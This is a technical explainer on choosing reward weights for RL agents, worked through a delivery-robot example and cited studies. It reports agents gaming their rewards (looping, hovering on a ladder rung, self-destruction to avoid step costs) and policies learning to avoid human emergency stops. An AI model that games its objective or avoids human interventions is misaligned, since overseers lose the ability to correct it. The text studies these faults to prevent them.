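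These are risks per trip, and the trips are only about 20 and 40 metres long. Knox and colleagues convert them into distances. Driving and staying parked score equally under the junction reward at one crash every 0.11 km, and under the LeTS-Drive reward at one every 1.02 km. Even the second rate is about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. That estimate is rough, since they took the crash rate for sober teenagers from police reports and multiplied it by 37, but no plausible correction would close the gap. One of the nine papers is about training a car for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

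The result also depends on how long a parked car keeps losing reward. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses 0.1 on each of the 1,200 steps before the time limit. With the same collision penalty but twice the time limit, the parked car's return would be −240 and the accepted risk would rise from 3.8% to 9%.

### The objection that the car will stop moving

There is a practical case for lenient penalties. An untrained driving agent crashes often, so a harsh crash penalty gives driving a lower return than standing still. The agent correctly learns this, stops driving, and never gets the practice it needs to become safe.

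The robot would have the same difficulty. Suppose that early in training it injures someone on one trip in ten. Its expected return for setting off is then 6 − 100 = −94, worse than the −70 for waiting until the time-out.

Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but they don't think a permanently lenient penalty solves the problem. The penalty that keeps a learner moving depends on how well it currently drives, so it would have to rise as the driving improved. But the true reward is part of the task description, and the task does not change as the agent improves. They suggest starting training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or adding shaping rewards with proper guarantees.

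They also describe a schedule in which the designer sets the true penalty from the acceptable risk, begins training with a smaller one, and raises it to the true value as the agent improves. With a penalty of −500, the clumsy robot's expected return for setting off is 6 − 50 = −44, so it keeps moving. The reduction is temporary, so it doesn't change which policy is best at the end. This argument seems right about what the reward should be, but Knox and colleagues trained no agents to test it, and they leave it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass their checks.

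Researchers still use hand-set penalties as a standard baseline. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that lose either 1 or 1000 points of reward for every step that ends outside the safe region. In the experiments with a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), those agents start from a policy that can already follow a flight path, partly to avoid poor early exploration. This is an example of the first of Knox and colleagues' suggestions.

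### Penalties that rule out any trade

So far the designer has been choosing how much risk to accept in exchange for time. Other designers want the agent to avoid an unsafe state whenever it can, however long that takes, and they need to know what penalty guarantees that every optimal policy will do so.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) answer part of the question for systems without randomness. They start from the set of states in which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car going too fast to stop before it hits a wall has left this set before it crashes, so the penalty has to affect earlier choices. They prove that some finite penalty, and any larger one, always keeps every optimal policy inside the set, and that the resulting policies are also the best of all the safe ones. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because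 very large ones can cause numerical problems and poor exploration.

The size of that penalty depends on how far ahead the failure lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works with a task that never ends, where an unsafe state traps the agent and gives it −C on every step from then on. Suppose all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a wrong action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps after the wrong action and then −C for ever. After a safe action it can earn at least r_min for ever. The safe action is certain to be better if

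r_min/(1 − γ) > r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − Cγᴴ/(1 − γ)

or, after rearranging,

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, but 6.46, about 60 times as much, if failure can take 200 steps. A penalty tested only on sudden failures may therefore be too weak for slow ones.

#### The minmax penalty

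When outcomes are partly random, every route may carry some risk, so "never fail" is not always possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, instead call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, wherever the agent starts. They look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe whatever the task rewards are, and call it the minmax penalty. Their formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

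min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards on a single step, and C no longer stands for the cost used above. The diameter, D, is the longest average time to reach an end, over all policies and starting states. The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, there is a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Taken literally, this definition makes C zero whenever two policies are equally safe, for instance when they pass a pillar on different sides. For most real tasks, the formula only makes sense if C is instead the smallest difference above zero.

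Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the choice of penalty with a chain of four states. Each move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads to the goal in two moves and the other leads into an unsafe state in one. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent's best choice is to go there, because that ends the episode sooner. The longer trip has a return of −2, so the reward for entering the unsafe state must be below −2. The formula gives the same answer, with R_min = −1, R_max = 0, D = 2 and C = 1.

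Now suppose each action at the start has the opposite effect 40% of the time, and r is the reward for entering the unsafe state. The safer action returns 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4r and the other returns 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6r, so the safer one is still better whenever r is below −2. D is now 1.6 and C is 0.2, so the formula gives −8. Any reward of −8 or below works here, but a penalty of 8 is four times what this task needs.

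The 2023 paper presented its formula as the exact threshold. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the theory, uses the diameter and controllability only to bound the threshold from above and below. It also proves that estimating the threshold accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do so efficiently in general.

For the delivery robot, the formula gives a much larger penalty than the hand calculation. Suppose injuries ended the episode and the only other rewards were +10 for a delivery and −0.1 per step. Rewards on a single step would span a range of 10, an episode would last at most 200 steps, and two routes might differ in risk by as little as one in a million. The penalty would be 10 × 200/0.000001 = 2 billion, which is 400 times the 5 million calculated by hand. The formula has to cover tasks in which the agent can earn the highest reward on every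 step, but the robot gets its +10 only once.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The theory applies to tasks without discounting in which unsafe states end the episode. The robot's injuries do not end the episode, so the guarantee does not cover them. The theory also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may want to distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby and suggest weighting the penalty by severity in future work.

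The theory also assumes that running forever is never worthwhile, so the agent has to reach some ending. A step limit lets it do so safely by waiting at the start until the episode times out. If every route through the building carries some risk, this policy causes the fewest injuries, and a large enough penalty makes it optimal. A designer who uses such a penalty has to be sure that a robot that does no work is better than one that very rarely hurts someone.

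#### Estimating the penalty during training

Calculating D and C directly would require knowing how every policy behaves from every state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead use the estimates of expected return that many learning algorithms already keep. Their method tracks the lowest and highest of these estimates. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the method replaces the reward with the lowest estimate minus the highest, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. They leave out C because, they argue, accidents in a random environment will lower the estimates and so increase the penalty.

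One experiment used a small grid with a pool of lava next to the starting point, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time. With fixed penalties between 0 and −5, small penalties produced agents that entered the lava, while large ones lengthened training. The learned penalty achieved a good balance between avoiding the lava and keeping training short, and it grew when random actions were made more frequent.

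In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The method failed much less often than an ordinary learning algorithm and two methods that limit expected collisions. It also earned less reward because its robot took longer routes around the hazards. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the rule to the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, and reports safe policies in continuous control tasks with no extra settings to tune. These results support using the shortcut in practice, but the theorem does not cover it, because the theorem assumes the true penalty and a perfectly optimised policy.

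Designers can also take safety out of the weighted sum and set a limit on harm instead. However, a limit on average harm still permits rare catastrophes, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

### Money as a common unit

A designer who accepts trade-offs must decide how many steps a broken parcel or an injury is worth. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The reward is then the expected change in net profit for everyone affected, and the features can be added without separate weights. They knew of no driving research that had trained an agent this way, although the practice is common in tasks where profit is the stated aim, such as share trading.

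Some prices are surprisingly easy to find. Government agencies, for example, already decide how much to spend on safety using a "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

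Suppose one unit of the robot's reward is a dollar. A delivery is then worth $10 and each step costs 10 cents, which might be reasonable. But a destroyed robot costs only $100, and an injury costs $1,000, which would barely pay for a hospital visit in many countries. With a penalty of $11.6 million for a fatal injury, the accepted risk for saving 50 steps, which cost $5, would be about one death in 2.3 million trips. Someone who finds that risk too high or too low can now say which price they disagree with.

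Other outcomes are harder to price. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking traffic law, where the penalties include fines, time lost in court and perhaps time in prison, in addition to the costs to the police and courts. Pricing can also be unfair. People with little money will pay less to avoid the same risk, so prices based on willingness to pay can give their safety a lower weight. Adding up profit across everyone affected also lets a dollar saved by the robot's owner offset a dollar's worth of danger to a passer-by, who gains nothing from the delivery.

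### Values from domain models

The numbers in a reward function can also come from models that specialists already use. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, compared rewards built on such models with rewards a programmer set by hand. They gave a simulated drone three tasks: dropping aid over a disaster area, crossing a game reserve without scaring the animals, and taking a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. Each task had five maps of 20 by 20 squares. For each task, the programmer wrote five reward functions, adjusting the numbers after watching each agent. Rigley and colleagues tested these five and one model-based reward on every map, for a total of 90 experiments.

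| Task | Rewards set by hand | Model behind the other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | +10 to +100 for a badly hit square, 0 to +100 for arriving, −1 otherwise | Predicted deaths × people affected × cost of damage |
| Game reserve | −10 or −50 for scaring animals away, +10 to +100 for arriving, 0 or −1 otherwise | Equations for predator and prey populations |
| Defibrillator | −1 or −10 for each delay of 10 or 20 seconds, 0 or +50 for arriving; or −1 per square | Survival rate by minutes to defibrillation |

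The models did best in the game reserve, where the model-based agent disturbed no animals on any of the five maps. The hand-set rewards led to significantly more disturbance, even though they penalised it directly. Part of the model's success may be due to a better feature. It marked different squares as harmful than the programmer did, and changing the penalty's weight would not have corrected that difference.

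In the disaster task, agents trained with the model-based reward relieved more total damage than the average for the five hand-set rewards on four of the five maps, and more damage per square on three. But on some maps, the best hand-set reward did better. The programmer got the best results with +10 for a badly hit square and +100 for arriving.

With the defibrillator, the model-based reward beat the average hand-set reward but only equalled the best one, a plain −1 per square. The drone had only one patient to reach, so both rewards favoured the shortest route. The survival model puts survival at 0.549 × t^(−0.584) after t minutes, which is 55% after one minute, 37% after two and 14% after ten. An early minute of delay therefore reduces survival far more than a late one, and a flat −1 does not reflect this difference. The model-based reward would be more useful if the drone had to choose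 between two patients.

Rigley and colleagues conclude that the models were more consistent and better on average. Comparing averages favours the models, because the hand-set average includes early drafts that a designer would throw away, such as a disaster reward that gave nothing for arriving. But a designer has to recognise the best draft, and the scores that identified it came largely from the same models. Those scores also gave the model-based agents an advantage, since their rewards came from the formulas used to judge them. A single programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards, and another might have done better or worse. The experiment shows most clearly that the results varied widely among five plausible sets of numbers for the same task.

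The model-based agents still used some hand-set numbers. In every task, Rigley and colleagues gave the agent +50 for arriving. In the defibrillator task, that is about 90 times the highest survival rate the model can produce. The disaster formula multiplies three predictions whose constant terms alone come to about 3.6 trillion, so +50 would have had little effect unless the squares were almost identical. In both tasks, the researchers also subtracted the highest value on the map from every square to stop the drone from circling over valuable squares. This penalizes every extra square by an amount that depends on the highest-valued square on the map. In the disaster task, one more very badly hit town would increase the penalty for flying over all the others.

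## Penalties for the agent's death and for running out of time

Two of the robot's five weights, −100 for destruction and −50 for a time-out, apply to events that end the episode. The robot then receives no further rewards or penalties, so the effect of these weights depends on what it would have gained or lost by continuing.

### Why ending an episode is an incentive

After an episode ends, all rewards are zero. An agent that faces further costs therefore gains by ending early, and one that is collecting bonuses gains by delaying the end.

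Suppose the robot starts 150 steps from the door, beside an open stairwell, and its designer raises the penalty per step from 0.1 to 1 to get it to the door sooner.

| What the robot does | Return, step cost 0.1 | Return, step cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers after 150 steps | −5 | −140 |
| Drives into the stairwell on step 1 | −100.1 | −101 |
| Waits for the time-out | −70 | −250 |

At the higher step cost, the robot gets the highest return by destroying itself. Delivering has a higher return only if the door is at most 110 steps away.

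If the robot can always wait safely, the designer can rule this out by checking that the destruction penalty exceeds the time-out penalty plus the step costs the robot would avoid by being destroyed on step 1. With the original weights, that sum is 50 + 19.9 = 69.9, so a penalty of 100 is enough. With a step cost of 1, the penalty would have to exceed 50 + 199 = 249.

Raising the destruction penalty to 250 would fix the ranking, but if the step cost represents the recipient's wait, it also shouldn't stop when the robot falls down the stairs, because the recipient is still waiting. The designer can keep applying it until step 200, which makes the return for falling −100 − 200 = −300. Destruction is then worse than waiting at any step cost, provided its penalty exceeds the one for a time-out.

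Designers also use the opposite incentive on purpose. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to perform physical skills, ended the episode when a part such as the torso or head touched the ground. The character then received no reward for the remaining time, which discouraged falls without a separate penalty. Ending episodes early also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor.

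Standard walking benchmarks often rely on the loss of future reward to discourage falls. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists what three of them give on the step where the robot fails. HalfCheetah gives an explicit penalty of 1, Go1 gives nothing, and Ant gives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small penalties. The Ant agent still has a strong reason to stay upright, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a fall loses it future bonuses worth up to 99.

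Negative rewards can weaken a safety rule that works by ending episodes early. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a method that turns each broken limit into a chance δ of termination and multiplies that step's reward by 1 − δ. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for power use, its reward is −2. Breaking a limit with δ = 0.5 raises this to −1, so the robot is rewarded for the violation. They therefore made every reward term non-negative, replacing the power penalty with a bonus for using little power. This suits a robot that has to hold its arm at a target for the whole episode, but a delivery robot with only non-negative rewards could collect more reward by taking longer.

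### Agents that avoid or seek death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run it. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the possible next observations may sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no action.

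Their first theorem shows that this kind of death has the same value as entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Two more theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment, assuming it always has some action whose value isn't zero:

- If all rewards are non-negative, it never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

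The proofs start from the fact that certain death has a value of exactly 0. With non-negative rewards, an action whose value isn't zero must be worth more than death, and with negative rewards, every way of staying alive is worth less. Shifting rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2. Half the time, the risky action ends the run before its reward arrives. The reward on step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk −1/3,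 so the risky action becomes the better one.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next. The question matters for the theory of AIXI, but much less for the delivery robot, because its simulator records when the robot is destroyed and its designer can give that event any weight.

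Martin and colleagues also consider an agent that has to learn how dangerous its environment is. The longer it survives, the closer its estimate of the risk on its own path falls towards zero, even if the true risk stays the same, because death, the one event that would correct the estimate, also ends the learning. This problem affects a single machine that learns only in the real world, but not a robot trained in simulation, where each crash leaves data behind and training starts again.

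They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could make an AI system destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

The robot can receive both positive and negative rewards, but every reward before its first delivery is negative. Until it discovers that deliveries earn a positive reward, it can only learn which failure has the smallest penalty. *RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case, training with penalties and no reward for the outcome, and task success fell to zero in every run.

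### What a time-out penalty does to risk

The designer may have added the −50 for a time-out to stop the robot from idling. As with injuries, it also makes the robot accept more danger. Take the 40-step route, and suppose that any accident destroys the robot halfway. A delivery returns 6 and an accident −100 − 2 = −102. The indifference point between setting off and idling then depends on what idling costs:

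| Time-out weight | Return from idling | Accepted chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 26/108 = 24% |
| −50 | −70 | 76/108 = 70% |

A designer who would accept at most a 1% chance of the agent being destroyed needs a destruction penalty of about 2,600 without the time-out penalty and about 7,600 with it.

Rewarding movement is another way to discourage idling. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a car-like robot +500 for escaping a dead end, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. At every step, the reward also includes the robot's speed, its turning rate and a bonus for moving towards the exit. The paper argues that the large terms dominate, which is true of any single step. But if speed and turning rate together average 1, driving in circles for 500 steps earns as much as escaping. With a discount factor of 0.99, the circling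 is worth at most 100, so here the discount keeps escaping more valuable than circling.

### Real endings and time-outs

A destroyed robot can earn no more reward, but a robot stopped by the simulator's step limit could have earned more, so the learning algorithm has to treat the two cases differently.

Many algorithms learn after each step, before the full return is known. They add the reward r just received to v(s′), their current estimate of the return from the next state, and move the estimate for the previous state towards the sum. This is called bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) sets out two correct ways to handle a time limit.

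If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when time runs out:

- at a real ending, the target is r
- on every other step, including a time-out, the target is r + γv(s′)

If the time limit is part of the task, the target is r whenever an episode ends, and the agent has to observe the time remaining.

Pardo and colleagues compared the options on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, staying put carried no penalty, and episodes stopped after three steps.

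| Agent | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Standard: no clock, treats time-outs as real endings | Heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time |
| Observes the remaining time | Heads for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| Bootstraps at time-outs | Heads for the goal worth 50, however far away |

The second agent is right if the world stops after three steps, the third is right if it continues, and the standard agent is wrong in both cases.

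In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. When the agent was given the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained some distance but would have ended in a fall. When it was trained with bootstrapping instead, on episodes of a few hundred steps, it then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours.

#### When the deadline is real

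In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target and rewarded its position only during the last second. They included the remaining time in the inputs to both the policy and the value estimate and switched off bootstrapping, which made training more stable.

Rudin and colleagues also had to prevent two side effects. If the rewarded period is too short, the robot learns to leap or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would crash a real machine, so the period has to be long enough to force the robot to stop in a stable position. The second side effect came from discounting: walking incurred penalties and later penalties counted for less, so the robot waited and then sprinted. To prevent this, they added a small penalty for standing still far from the target.

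After training, the robot kept walking when the remaining-time input was held constant, and a larger constant value produced a slower, safer gait.

#### When the limit exists only in the simulator

Bootstrapping at time-outs is now normal when the time limit exists only in the simulator. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. A designer can still undo the benefit of bootstrapping by adding a time-out penalty.

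The penalty's effect depends on whether the robot observes the clock. Suppose it doesn't, and the robot is about to step to a point 60 steps from the door, where the expected return is 10 − 6 = 4. The correct target is −0.1 + 4 = 3.9. If one visit in ten falls on step 200, and the algorithm treats the time-out as a real ending, the target for that visit is −50.1. The estimate settles near 0.9 × 3.9 − 0.1 × 50.1 = −1.5, so the robot learns to avoid a good corridor because the simulator sometimes stopped there.

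If the robot does observe the clock, it learns to take risks near the deadline. Suppose it can reach the door in 8 steps through the busy lobby or in 20 steps by a safe corridor. With plenty of time, the lobby saves 1.2, so with an injury penalty of 1,000 the robot accepts a risk of up to one injury in about 830 trips. With 10 steps left, the corridor is too long, and the alternative to the lobby is to wait for the time-out at −51. The lobby is then better by 60.2, and the robot accepts up to one injury in 17 trips. Without the time-out penalty, the limit would be one in 98, because the episode would still end before the robot could deliver safely. Bootstrapping, with no clock and no time-out penalty, restores the limit of one in 830.

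The same error can arise when a person stops the robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes fine-tuning policies using emergency stops. In one test on a simulated lunar lander, the researchers attached no reward or penalty to a stop, so the policy should have stayed as it was. When they marked stops as real endings, the policy learned to avoid them anyway, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend treating a stop as a truncation, so that only the chosen penalty discourages stops.

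### Survival bias in learned rewards

Rewards learned from demonstrations can give an agent an unintended incentive to end an episode early or late. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called a discriminator is trained to distinguish the agent's steps from an expert's. The agent's reward for a step increases with D, the probability the discriminator assigns to the step being the expert's. Common rewards include −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

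*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with the first. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, the final step 2/3 and the step back 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78 and the loop 2.44, so the agent gets more reward by looping than by copying the expert exactly.

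This survival bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, where staying upright earns reward. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

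An always-negative reward has the opposite fault: it encourages the agent to end episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards able to take either sign avoid both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that such rewards aren't always enough. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy steps, so the reward is mostly negative and the agent learns to finish early. Their evidence favours dealing directly with the zero reward that follows the end of an episode, because the sign of the other rewards matters only in comparison with that zero.

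Their repair adds an absorbing state after every real ending, with a marker so the discriminator can recognise it, and learns its reward from the expert's and the agent's trajectories like any other. If r(end) is that reward, the return from the last step T becomes

r(last step) + γ r(end) + γ² r(end) + …

If D is also 0.5 in the absorbing state and the other rewards stay the same, each step after the goal gives 0.69, and the direct route beats the loop by 0.69. Penalizing the delivery robot for the recipient's wait after the robot's destruction was the same repair done by hand. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out the drawbacks of adding an absorbing state, which turns a task that ends into one that doesn't and requires the designer to modify the environment.

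Other learned rewards have the same weakness. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent trained with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player uses a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward also rewarded the agent for being close to success. Finishing would have ended the reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

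### Choosing and testing the two weights

The weight on the time-out depends on whether anything happens in the building at step 200. If the recipient leaves then, the time-out is an outcome, so its weight should match the harm from a missed delivery, and the robot's observations should include the clock. If nothing happens, the weight should be zero and the algorithm should bootstrap.

Without a time-out, the step penalty and the discount factor determine how bad it is to wait forever. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, waiting forever gives a return of −0.1/(1 − γ), which is −10 with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and −100 with 0.999. At −100, waiting behind a locked door is as bad as being destroyed, and without discounting it is worse. The robot therefore needs a harmless way to stop, such as an action that reports failure and ends the trip.

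Declaring a task done needs a weight too. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour can be sensitive to this weight. The researchers trained a model that makes an image, checks it and either repairs it or declares it done. With a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a wrong image done, final accuracy was 82%. The researchers then added a bonus for correctly stopping and a penalty for editing an image that was already right. These changes made stopping worthwhile at 50% confidence that the image was right, and accuracy fell to 79%. Of the 116 final failures, 112 were wrong images that the model had declared done.

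The robot's longest useful trip takes 200 steps and has a return of 10 − 20 = −10, so the penalty for reporting failure should be greater than 10. Otherwise, the robot will abandon deliveries it could complete. The penalty should also be much smaller than the one for destruction. A penalty of 20 meets both conditions.

The designer sets the destruction weight from the robot's price or from the risk they accept, measured against the best safe alternative, which is now reporting failure. They should then check that no safe way of continuing scores worse than being destroyed, and repeat the check whenever another weight changes.

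Some faults appear only in training, so it helps to count deliveries, destructions, reported failures and time-outs separately. One good test is to place the robot near a locked door and an open stairwell, where it should report failure and stay out of the stairwell. Another test is to double the step limit and train again. If the limit is only a convenience, the policy should hardly change. With the original −50 penalty, it might change a lot, because idling for 400 steps returns −90, and the robot would then accept an 89% chance of destruction instead of 70%.

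*DERAIL* (2020) provides two tests for the learning code. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early for a final state. Every reward is +1 in one test, so the agent should stay, and −1 in the other, so it should leave. Code biased towards early or late endings does well on one test and badly on the other, so the designer needs to run both.

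## Penalties for harm the agent does to others

The robot loses 1,000 for each person injured, but the designer still has to decide whether to penalise every injury in the building or use a perpetration feature to penalise only those the robot causes.

Suppose someone slips on the wet lobby floor about once every 10,000 steps, wherever the robot is. If the reward function penalizes every injury, each step lowers the robot's reward by another 0.1 on average, which doubles its step penalty. The robot learns to hurry so that its episode ends before the next fall, but people keep slipping afterwards.

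Counting every injury also has the advantage of giving the robot a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the robot finds a puddle that has a 1% chance of making someone fall, and warning people takes 30 steps. Giving the warning reduces its reward by 3 but avoids an expected penalty of 10, so the robot gives it. With only a perpetration feature, the warning would still reduce its reward by 3 but avoid no penalty, so the robot would drive on. But a robot that is penalised for every injury would also knock one person over to stop two others from falling. Few designers want that, so many will need both features, each with its own weight.

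### Standing by, diverting or pushing

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small grid world called PushOrSwitch that separates these choices. A trolley is heading for five people while the agent walks to a goal square. If the agent does nothing, the five die. The agent can pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where three people die, or push a bystander in front of the trolley, which kills the bystander and saves everyone else.

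Suppose the reward has a penalty for each death and an extra penalty for each death the agent causes. Diverting causes three deaths and pushing causes one. The table also includes a separate penalty for pushing, and leaves out the small penalty for extra steps.

| Per death | Extra per death caused | Extra for pushing | Stand by | Divert | Push | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −500 | −300 | −100 | push |
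| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −300 | −100 | stand by |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −500 | −600 | −200 | push |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | −500 | −1,800 | −600 | stand by |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | −500 | −300 | −400 | divert |
| 100 | 50 | 400 | −500 | −450 | −550 | divert |

With only the first two penalties, the agent never diverts, whatever their sizes, because diverting causes three deaths and pushing causes one. It pushes if the extra penalty is less than four times the basic one, and otherwise stands by. A designer who wants the agent to divert therefore needs the third feature, the penalty for pushing. People have a strong aversion to causing direct, personal harm, according to the psychological research that Rosen and colleagues draw on. With a basic penalty of 100, the agent diverts if the extra penalty per death caused is below about 67 and the penalty for pushing is more than 200 plus twice the extra penalty.

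The agent's choice also depends on how many people are at risk. With the weights in the fourth row, the agent stands by when five people are on the main track but pushes when there are seven, because standing by would then score −700 and pushing −600. To rule out pushing altogether, the designer needs a penalty for pushing that is larger than the total penalty for the most deaths a push could prevent.

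### Deciding what the agent caused

A common test of causation is whether the injury would still have happened if the agent had behaved differently. In a simulator, the designer can run this test by restoring a saved state, replacing the agent's actions with some baseline behaviour, and replaying the episode with the same random numbers.

The feature has to compare each outcome with the baseline person by person. Suppose the baseline is standing by, which leads to five deaths, while diverting kills three other people and pushing kills one other person. Subtracting the baseline total would give −2 for diverting and −4 for pushing. This lowers every count by five, so the agent would rank its options as if the feature counted all deaths. The feature should instead count the people who died but would have lived under the baseline, which gives three for diverting and one for pushing.

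Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose the robot is rolling towards someone and could brake. If the baseline is to send the motors no new command, the robot hits the person in the baseline too, so the feature records no harm from failing to brake. If the baseline is a robot that never left its bay, the collision counts, but so does an injury to someone who took the stairs because the robot was using the lift, and fell.

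The test can also miss a cause. If two robots push a shelf onto someone and either push would have been enough, the harm would still happen with one robot removed, so neither gets a penalty. The designer of a fleet could replace all the robots' actions at once and split the penalty among them.

A ban on a type of action, such as pushing people, doesn't require testing whether the agent caused harm, but it also penalises pushing someone out of danger. MoralityGym supports both bans on actions and rules about harm the agent causes. Rosen and colleagues leave rules based on responsibility or counterfactuals to future work.

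#### Omissions

If the baseline is standing still, an agent that does nothing never counts as causing harm. Rosen and colleagues collect dilemmas from philosophy, including one in which Smith kills a child in a bathtub and Jones lets a child drown. With this baseline, a perpetration feature penalises Smith but not Jones.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, offer a usable rule: the agent receives a reward of −1 when it performs a prohibited action, and also when it fails to perform an obligatory action that is available in its current state. A robot could, for instance, have a duty to sound an alarm whenever it sees an injured person and the alarm is working. Defining the duty this way limits the robot's responsibility to situations the designer has named.

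The designer also has to decide how often the penalty applies. If it applies only once, sounding the alarm after missing the first step does not reduce the robot's penalty. A penalty on each step of delay preserves the incentive to sound it. MoralityGym penalizes breaking a rule about actions or causes only the first time in an episode, so a second push adds no penalty under that rule, though a separate count of people harmed can still rise.

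Rewarding rescues instead of penalising failures to help is risky. If a robot earned a reward of 50 for each person it helped up, and the penalty for causing a fall were below 50, it would gain by tripping people.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

Rosen and colleagues built 98 trolley-style problems to test whether agents follow several moral rules in order of priority. They call each rule a norm, which prescribes or prohibits something measurable, and a ranked list of norms a morality chain. The Utility chain counts all harm, putting humans first, then animals, then robots. The Dual-Process chain puts avoiding direct, personal harm to humans above reducing the number of humans harmed, and repeats this pair for animals and robots. Each chain also has a version that puts avoiding harm to the agent just above reducing the number of robots harmed.

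A policy gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and its overall score is their weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher weight is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that matters. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1. The scores for PushOrSwitch, measuring deaths as a share of five, are then:

| Choice | No personal harm ranked first | Fewest deaths ranked first |
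|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 0.004 | 0.796 |

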